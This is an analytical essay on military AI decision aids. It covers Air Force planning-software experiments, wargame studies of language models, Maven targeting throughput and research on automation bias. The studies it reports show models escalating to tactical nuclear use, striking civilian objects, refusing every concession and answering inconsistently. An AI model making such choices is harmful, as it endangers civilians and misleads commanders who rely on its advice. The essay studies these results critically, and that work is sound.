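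A more important difference is that only the DASH-1 figure measures how long the human and the software together took to reach a decision. The others measure only how long the software took to produce its options. In DASH-2, the software was 952 seconds faster than the staff. An officer who spent more than 95 seconds reading each of ten options would use up all the time saved. Checking 300 options for one problem at that pace would take almost eight hours.

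An officer who needs only a valid plan can stop checking at the first one. If 70 percent of options are valid, this takes an average of 1.4 checks, so most of the time saving remains. But an officer who wants the best plan has to compare several, or rely on the software to put the best ones first. According to Collins, the DASH-2 systems ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. The officer then needs to know how good the top few options are, which an average over all 6,000 doesn't show. The commander of the squadron that hosts the experiments told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision, but that the number of available decisions is growing "faster and faster".

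The reported times also leave out the work of converting the spreadsheets and text, which someone at the winning company did before timing began. In a real headquarters, new data would keep arriving, so this work would recur throughout the day.

Software still has an advantage in speed. A plan that takes software a minute to draft and another ten minutes to correct would be ready before one that takes a staff 19 minutes. One DASH-3 participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using the output this way seems better supported than the claim that software already plans better than people. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could execute.

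### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One tool recommended actions, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies' tools exchanged data through software that the Air Force's research laboratory built. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and completed five or six with the new tool. That gain is much smaller than 400 times, but it is closer to what a headquarters needs to know.

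His comparison has its own problems, since his team had also gained a week of practice. The software's developers sat behind the operators and made changes during testing. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed, and neither article gives the share of options that were valid. That share matters more when one tool's output feeds another, because errors compound from step to step, as they do when software builds an event record.

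Another DASH round followed in July. Henley (2026), in *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, describes teams building tools to recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, so a permitted action could become forbidden. Laboratory software compared runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. This sounds like a better test than those of 2025, but Henley gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make a single validity percentage harder to interpret.

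### What an independent trial would need

An outside body would have to run the trial, decide what to measure before starting, and publish results for every system. Half the crews should start with the software and half without it, then swap. Each crew should face both familiar and unfamiliar problems. A third condition would give crews an ordinary search tool for the briefing documents. If the search tool raised their score from 48 to 80 percent, much of the software's advantage in DASH-3 would have come from retrieving information from the tables, and a cheaper product might be enough.

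The judges should not know who or what wrote each plan, as in the CADET study. Several judges should grade each plan independently. The clock should run from the arrival of the problem until a commander approves a plan, including any time spent preparing data and checking options. Planting a few realistic faults in the record, such as a duplicated report or an old position for a missile battery, would also help, because the DASH teams worked from a briefing someone had already verified.

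The trial would need many more problems. Detecting an improvement from 70 to 80 percent validity, with an 80 percent chance of success and the usual 5 percent significance level, takes about

*n* = 7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

independent answers from each side. That is expensive for plans that take a human team 19 minutes, but not compared with buying the wrong system for a whole air force.

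Finally, somebody has to test how good the valid plans are, because one may lose twice as many aircraft as another. The organisers could have the crews carry out their chosen plans in a simulator against an opposing team that makes its own decisions.

### Early tests of crisis decisions

Researchers have studied a very different kind of option by asking language models what a government should do in an international crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise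 both studies in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adds that the models in Lamparth's study failed to account for meaningful differences between opponents.

These results were an early warning, but developers have since replaced the models several times. The comparison with experts is still valuable because most later work doesn't include one.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined what models chose to attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and on dual-use ones, such as a power station that serves both a city and an army base. He also scored the civilian harm the models accepted, using a measure he adapted from military doctrine.

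All three models attacked civilian objects, which breaches the principle of distinction in the law of war. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so Drinkall argues that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A single-question test would have missed this rise, although the models may also have faced a worse war in later turns.

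The experiment used general-purpose models that hadn't been adapted for military use, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how an adapted system would behave. A deployed system could also block any target on a no-strike list, even if the model proposed it. This filter would miss anything left off the list, and it wouldn't help much with dual-use objects, where the decision depends on how much harm is acceptable.

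### Frontier models as opposing leaders

Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action, up to 1,000, but showed the models only descriptions. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident,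 and told only the side whose action it had replaced.

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each model appeared 14 times, counting its game against itself as two appearances, so 7 percent means one appearance.

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
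| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 percent of the games, but this includes alerts and demonstrations, so it is not the rate of nuclear attack. All-out war happened three times, and two of those were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The models' use of tactical nuclear weapons in most of their appearances is more worrying.

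No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and never beat another model. In games with one, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. A fair test would run each scenario with and without a deadline. If the effect is real, a staff officer who added "we must decide by 2000 hours" to a question could change the model's advice.

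### The same question, a different answer

Jensen and colleagues took a simpler approach that allowed many more trials. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the text described the threat. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The escalation questions offered five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

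Models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of their answers on escalation. They chose nuclear threats much more often, and the two options together made up 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Results varied a lot from run to run, as the next table shows, even though the researchers changed only the order of the options, which they shuffled each time.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
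|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

On 11 percent of the escalation prompts, a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. Shrivastava and colleagues had found similar inconsistency in military crisis simulations, where rewording a prompt or running it again changed the decision.

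An officer who asks a model only once can't see how much its answers vary between runs. If the model would recommend a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a single answer has an 80 percent chance of leaving it out, and there is a 33 percent chance that five answers would all leave it out. The officer may then mistake a chance result for a considered judgement.

Developers can make a model's answers more repeatable by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness. But a lower setting may only hide the inconsistency, because the model would repeat one of several answers that were almost equally likely. Consistent models are also not necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9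 percent.

The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a headquarters that used such a model to predict an enemy's moves would need to know whether the gap came from evidence about that enemy or from the general tone of the model's training text.

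### How much do the simulations prove?

Critics can reasonably object that the models were playing a game. Payne's games rewarded victory, and one side always won, so a model had little reason to concede. A model that imitates a fictional leader might give much calmer advice to a real one. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues partly addresses this objection, because its models made recommendations with no contest to win, and nuclear use was rare. But the two results are closer than they look. A 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, gives a 28 percent chance over a whole game if the turns are independent. That is still well below the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's table, so the game or the models he used probably made a difference.

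Role-play is also an intended use. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to build a planning system with language models. The system is meant to include automated wargames of proposed plans, in which a person or a model has to play the enemy. If the simulated enemy never backs down, a plan meant to pressure the enemy into withdrawing will fail every time, even if it would work on a real government.

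A model's recommendations can change with the wording of the prompt, which weakens any claim about what the model tends to do. Touchent, for instance, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Jensen and colleagues measured part of this effect by adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models when the added text mentioned a strategic strike. A military developer could reduce the problem by standardizing the wording and testing it thoroughly. But the prompt would still include a commander's description of the crisis, and two honest officers could describe it differently.

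The lack of a human baseline is harder to answer. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people make the same choices under the same rules, so their results can't show that models are more warlike than politicians or generals. The experts might also have given different answers if asked the same question five times. Jensen and colleagues want future work to collect expert answers for this reason. The results do support comparisons between models, and they show that a single answer doesn't reliably predict what a model will recommend next time.

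The fixed list of options may also have distorted the choices. It left out private messages, consulting allies and asking for more information, all milder choices that real advisers would have. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Only one of the alternatives the models proposed included anything nuclear. The nuclear rates might therefore be lower if models answered in free text.

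Newer models have also replaced the ones tested in all these studies, and they may behave better. But the studies used different scenarios and scoring, so their results can't show whether models are improving. Armed forces can also be using older models than the public, since certifying new software for classified networks may take months. The useful part of this research is the method, which a defence ministry could rerun on the exact model and instructions it planned to use.

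### Why tactical success doesn't carry over

People can check software's choice of weapon, for example by confirming that a missile has the range to reach its target. Developers can test the software on thousands of invented problems and correct its rules when it recommends an infrared weapon for use in cloud. Advice on a nuclear crisis is harder to check because experts disagree about the right response, and there have been too few such crises to learn from by trial and error.

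One DASH-3 problem involved protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. Suppose the software proposes sending two destroyers and a fighter patrol. The judges can confirm that the ships will arrive in time, the fighters have enough fuel and the jammers cover the right frequencies, so the plan is valid. But if the ship is drifting towards a rival's coast during a crisis, the rival may see either an escort mission or the start of an attack. Whether to send the destroyers then depends on what the rival's leaders believe, what they have been told privately, and how much risk of war the government will accept to save the crew. The 20-page briefing included none of this, and a validity score of 97 percent does not measure whether sending the destroyers is the right decision.

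The results on crisis decisions make generalising from one task to another look even less safe, because models behaved inconsistently across closely related questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most. All eight models almost always advised against acquiring nuclear weapons, but they differed widely on whether to threaten to use them. If a test on nuclear escalation can't predict a model's answers on nuclear arms control, a test on matching missiles to targets is unlikely to predict either.

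A model that makes reckless choices when playing a president in a wargame may still be good at calculating fuel or finding a free tanker aircraft, and an air force would be foolish to reject it for those jobs because of its wargame results. But an officer can ask the same chat tool both kinds of question, and fifty sound answers about tankers are no reason to trust its answer on how the enemy will react to a strike.

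## What happens to human judgement when advice outpaces checking?

A person can catch a bad recommendation only by spending time on it, and software can add recommendations much faster than an army can add people to check them. Katrina Manson, the reporter who wrote the history of Maven, says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

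That figure describes capacity, and it is thinly sourced. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, traces the fivefold increase to one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. The review also says America can "identify and hit" 5,000 targets a day, a much bigger claim than being able to process them. Actual strikes have been fewer. US Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran and about 6,000 in the first ten days, an average of about 600 a day, according to Bateman and Manson (2026) in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*.

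Suppose, for illustration, that 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day without a break, giving them a combined 14,400 minutes a day. Suppose also that a real check takes ten minutes, during which someone watches the video, looks up the age of the record and asks who else uses the building.

| Items a day | Minutes available for each | Share that can get a ten-minute check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 100% |
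| 1,440 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 29% |

The reviewers can check everything with time to spare at the old rate, but they would need 50 more people at the new one. Twenty is an invented number, but it isn't absurdly low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite an assessment that 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

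The reviewers now have to choose between checking some items thoroughly and checking all of them hastily. If 5 percent of the 5,000 items are wrong, there are 250 mistakes a day. Thorough checks on a random 1,440 items would find about 72 of them if none of the checks failed. Hasty checks on all 5,000 would find more only if each had more than a 29 percent chance of catching a mistake. A three-minute look might well catch coordinates that fall in the sea, but it is much less likely to catch a building that changed hands last year.

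Reviewers can also be short of time during busy hours even when the daily average looks ample. If ten of the reviewers are on duty at a time and half of a day's 1,000 items arrive during two hours of heavy fighting, they have 2.4 minutes for each item.

Most of the new speed comes from the steps before the decision. Bateman and Manson explain that the language models speed up the processes around finding targets in images, but don't find the targets themselves. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson adds that Central Command says AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. However, watching a video still takes its full running time.

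Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is a reporter's account of one soldier's experience, and it doesn't include how many of the targets were wrong. If other people had already checked them, his fast clicking may have done no harm, but his approval would have added nothing, and a commander would be wrong to count it as a check.

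### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farm trailer that the software labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, for example by overlooking a launcher in plain view that the software hasn't marked.

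Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgement. A person with calibrated trust avoids both algorithm aversion and over-reliance, because they rely on the system only as much as its accuracy on the task warrants.

How much an officer should rely on a system depends on her own accuracy as well as the system's. Suppose she identifies vehicles as friendly or hostile and is right 80 percent of the time, while a system whose errors are independent of hers is right 90 percent of the time. When they disagree, either the system is right and she is wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) or she is right and the system is wrong (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The system is right in 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 percent, of the disagreements, so if she has no time to look again, she should defer to it. If the system were right only 60 percent of the time, it would be right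 in just 27 percent of the disagreements, and she should keep her own answer.

Even in the first case, deferring would be wrong in 31 percent of the disagreements. So accepting bad advice once, or refusing good advice once, doesn't prove automation bias or aversion. To tell whether people trust a system too much, someone has to know its error rate on that task. That is hard for an outsider because armed forces publish few detection figures, and it may be just as hard for the officer.

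### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, and most checks find nothing. If a system is wrong once in 200 items and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends about 33 hours on checks for every mistake found. If it is wrong once in ten, finding a mistake takes 100 minutes. Even without doing this calculation, a tired reviewer can notice that the last hundred checks made no difference.

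Good past performance lowers vigilance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still be safer overall, even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose System A is wrong on 10 percent of items and its reviewers catch 60 percent of the mistakes, so 4 percent of all items go through wrong. If System B is wrong on 1 percent and its less vigilant reviewers catch only 10 percent of the mistakes, 0.9 percent of all items go through wrong.

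Problems arise when B's accuracy falls, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage. If B is now wrong on 10 percent of items and the reviewers haven't noticed, 9 percent of items pass review with errors, more than twice as many as with A.

Anchoring is another reason. People tend to stay close to the first number or label they see, so a reviewer who reads "launcher, 0.91" before looking at the image will probably look for signs of a launcher. A short list of options can have a similar effect on a commander. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* cites researchers at the University of Southern Denmark who warn that when a system presents one option, or a few, people find it hard to choose anything else. It also cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. If every option on the list were a strike, anchoring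 and action bias would reinforce each other.

Sharing responsibility can also weaken checking. The analyst may expect the officer to look at the evidence, while the officer assumes the analyst already has, and both may assume an engineer tested the software. If three people each have an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a mistake, only 12.5 percent of mistakes get past all three. If two of them leave the checking to the third, half get through, even though all three still sign the approval form.

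Trust can also grow for poor reasons. In Somalia, where US forces first used Maven's algorithms, the detection boxes flickered on and off and marked far too many things, so the analysts stopped using them. Their decision looks more like good sense than algorithm aversion. Someone from the project then worked alongside them and persuaded them to try again. During a tense live operation, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had seen. Hendrix's interview with Manson describes this as one of the first breakthroughs, after which even sceptics began to change their minds.

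The detection of the man in the bush was more memorable than a spreadsheet of results, but it was only one detection, and a poor detector will produce a few impressive ones if it marks nearly everything. Manson says the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years. A useful test would have counted the people the software found, the people it missed and its false alarms over several weeks.

### Civilians, cadets and enemy aircraft

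The largest experiment on this question in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They could compare features such as the shape of the tail and wing tips with a guide. After five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, each person did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. They gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training"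 or as still being in training, and chose at random whether the advice was correct. Some rounds had no advice, for comparison.

Overall, people changed their answer after advice 23 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected this to depend on a person's background in AI, which they measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, people with the least background switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

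The curve doesn't measure automation bias directly, because switching is sometimes right. A person who always ignored the machine would appear highly sceptical on this measure, even if the machine's advice was good. The researchers also have some evidence on accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But the effect on any one person is small. The main statistical model, which also includes factors such as the difficulty of the round and the type of adviser, explains only about 2 percent of the variation in switching.

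People also held human and AI advisers to different standards. They switched most often for a fully trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for mistakes rather than just switching, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a person could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

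| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Its percentages are about twice as high as those in the second row, mainly because it leaves out the rounds with correct advice, where nobody could make this mistake. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had wrong advice, their 20 errors came in 258 rounds, a rate of 7.8 percent. The same calculation for civilians gives 18.0 percent. Both are close to the regression's estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent, which are the better figures for a commander who wants to know what happens when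 the system gives wrong advice.

The cadets therefore followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The reason is less clear, because the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The regression still finds a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

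Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets were more careful than the civilians, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, but background in AI had no significant effect in the regression, which makes it harder to credit AI lessons in particular. The cadets might also have been more careful because the army selects careful people, because identifying aircraft felt like their job, or because they took the survey in 2025. The civilians took it in 2022, so ChatGPT's release and three years of public argument about chatbots fell largely between the two surveys. The researchers reply that matching pictures to a guide doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This is true of a person's first answer, but less obviously true of how they respond when a machine disagrees with that answer.

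The figures for correct advice need even more caution. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice. If the conditions were equally likely, 236 cadets would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the study counts 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice, so keeping that answer wasn't a rejection. If half the rounds had correct advice, the 44 and 45 percent figures would mean that cadets rejected it about 89 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who got three quarters of the practice rounds right. These figures probably can't support the researchers' conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

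The same overlap would make automation bias look milder than it was. People whose wrong first answer matched the wrong advice had no right answer to give up, so among those who started out right, the share who switched to the machine's wrong answer must have been higher than the table suggests.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, 8.5 percent of the time against 4.6 percent. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. But the researchers chose correct and incorrect advice at random for both descriptions, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The description alone was enough to increase reliance, and a similar description could appear in a sales brochure as easily as in a test report.

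The experiment didn't take place in a headquarters, and the cadets risked nothing by being wrong. They were volunteers who received a tiny amount of course credit. They looked at one picture with a definite answer, whereas a targeting officer may have to weigh an old report against a blurred video. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct an answer after the adviser gave no advice. Those errors might matter just as much in a war, since nobody reviews a launcher that the software didn't list.

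### What officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and they were closer to running a campaign than cadets, who will not do so for another twenty years. He asked each officer to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. He varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

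Officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was higher for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. Officers also trusted AI more when it had some human oversight and when international rules governed its use. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

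The preferences are reasonable, but their effects are modest. Ratings for the highest and lowest precision differed by less than half a point on the five-point scale. Before saying how much they trusted the technology, the officers also knew things a real user wouldn't, such as the number of civilian deaths. The survey measured stated attitudes, and an officer who says in a classroom that strikes call for more caution may still click "accept" when tired and facing 200 waiting items.

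Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may also approve systems they don't trust. An officer could do so because a superior has already bought the system, or because the alternative is no picture of the battlefield at all. Greater scepticism wouldn't lead such an officer to check more.

### What does a deadline change?

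The experiments on aircraft identification put people under time pressure, but they can't isolate its effect. In the harder rounds of the nine-country survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often, but they had less time and the pictures also hid more of the aircraft. Relying more on advice when you can see less is sensible, so the increase isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Horowitz and Kahn didn't set out to separate the effects of time and visibility. They relied on earlier research, much of it in medicine and aviation, for the claim that time limits make automation bias more likely.

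To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to show everyone the same pictures with the same features visible and change only the time allowed, perhaps to 7 seconds for some people, 30 for others and two minutes for the rest. The clock should start when the advice appears, because people in a rushed headquarters have less time to question the machine as well as less time to form a first impression. The researchers should also count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. If a deadline increased both, people would be performing worse overall. An increase only in accepting wrong advice would be much stronger evidence that haste makes people defer.

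The result would probably depend on whose answer stands when someone does nothing. Participants in these surveys gave their own answer first and had to change it to follow the adviser, whereas the artillery targeter saw the machine's answer first. People who run out of time tend to leave things as they are, which favours their own answer in the surveys and the machine's in the headquarters. The surveys could therefore underestimate how often people would accept wrong targets from a list, even if they were otherwise realistic.

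A designer can change the effect of a deadline, without changing the software's accuracy, by choosing what happens when nobody responds. A rushed officer will miss some good targets if recommendations expire unless someone approves them, and will let through some bad ones if they go ahead unless someone objects.

### Vincennes and Patriot

It isn't enough to tell crews to trust their machines less. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Severe time pressure did not make them defer to the computer.

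During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friends from enemies. Human mistakes followed, and they were more likely because units relied on the automated settings by default.

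A rule to believe the computer might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Tornado, and a rule to distrust it would have done the reverse. Both crews needed a way to check, in the time they had, whether that particular output was reliable. To identify an aircraft, they might use a second sensor that fails for different reasons, a radio call, or a list of scheduled flights.

Neither case closely resembles the use of a modern planning tool. Both involved air defence, where a crew may have minutes or less to act and believes it is under attack. An officer choosing among fixed buildings for tomorrow's strikes is usually not under that pressure. The word "bias" also simplifies what happened. People on the Vincennes had to interpret several pieces of information at once, and the Patriot crews were following procedures that others had written.

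People should hardly intervene at all in some tasks. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. During the catapult launch, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, pilots are to "remain out of the loop" but watch closely.

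The pilots' trust is well calibrated because they have good evidence for it. A launch follows known physics, crews have repeated it many thousands of times, and everyone on deck can see within seconds whether it worked. An officer who approves a strike, by contrast, may never learn whether the software identified the target correctly, because the building is gone, nobody inspects the site, and the target may be recorded only as "destroyed". Without that information, neither the officer nor the developer can estimate how often the system is wrong, and experience will make people more confident but no more accurate.

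### Losing the skill to check

A human check is useful only if the human can do the task. Suppose an analyst spends two years confirming the software's labels on drone video and rarely has to find anything unaided. She may become slower at telling a launcher from a fuel truck, or less sure of herself when she disagrees with a label. If she and her colleagues then need 15 minutes for a proper check instead of ten, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example can check only 960 of the 5,000 items, or 19 percent. New analysts are worse off because they may never have learned to do the work without the software.

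Lushenko reports that critics warn of software eroding skill, but the evidence here is indirect. In the nine-country survey, people who got none of the practice rounds right switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. This suggests a possible spiral in which less skilled people rely more on AI and so have less chance to practise. But the survey compared different people on one day. To show that software erodes skill, researchers would have to test analysts without it, both before they started using it and a year or two later, and compare them with analysts who had carried on by hand.

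Some lost skills don't matter, such as staff officers' speed with acetate sheets when the digital map is reliable. Kahn points out that armed forces have been moving work from operators to machines since the mechanical bombsights of the Second World War, and that pilots now mostly supervise systems that handle stability and navigation. She hopes AI will similarly free people for harder questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war.

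The effect on human judgement depends on how the organisation uses the time it saves. If software cuts the work on each target from an hour to ten minutes, a headquarters can use the 50 minutes saved to examine the legal and factual questions, or it can process six times as many targets. The jump from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day suggests the second choice. Cutting a cell from 2,000 people to 20 also removes informal checks. A clerk who recognised a street name, or a driver who had been there the month before, might have noticed a mistake even though checking was not their job.

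Skills also matter when the system stops working. A headquarters that loses its data links to jamming has to go back to radios and paper at a critical moment. Staff can practise for this by turning the software off during exercises, which also shows how much they have forgotten.

### Bias or orders?

Many rushed approvals don't involve automation bias, which is a fault in one person's judgement. A commander who requires 20 reviewers to clear 5,000 items a day ensures that at least 71 percent will not get a ten-minute check. Even reviewers who knew exactly how unreliable the software is would have to approve most of the list without that check. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction. They write that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies in decisions made higher up.

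The Patriot units' habit of using the automated settings was partly a matter of this kind, as is the level of confidence at which commanders allow a strike. The length of human reviews in Gaza is disputed. Kahn and colleagues argue that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected thresholds that commanders had accepted. Project Ploughshares repeats the reports of 20-second reviews and sees a risk of rubber-stamping. The two accounts place responsibility on different people. This distinction will also matter in judging how far staff relied on Maven before the strike on the school at Minab.

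Orders needn't be explicit to have this effect. If a headquarters reports the number of targets processed each day but never the number of mistakes caught, people will learn that the first number matters more. An officer may have to justify rejecting a recommendation in writing but can accept one with a click. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people usually blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. That ought to make officers hesitate, but a unit that treats every missed target as a failure can easily reverse this.

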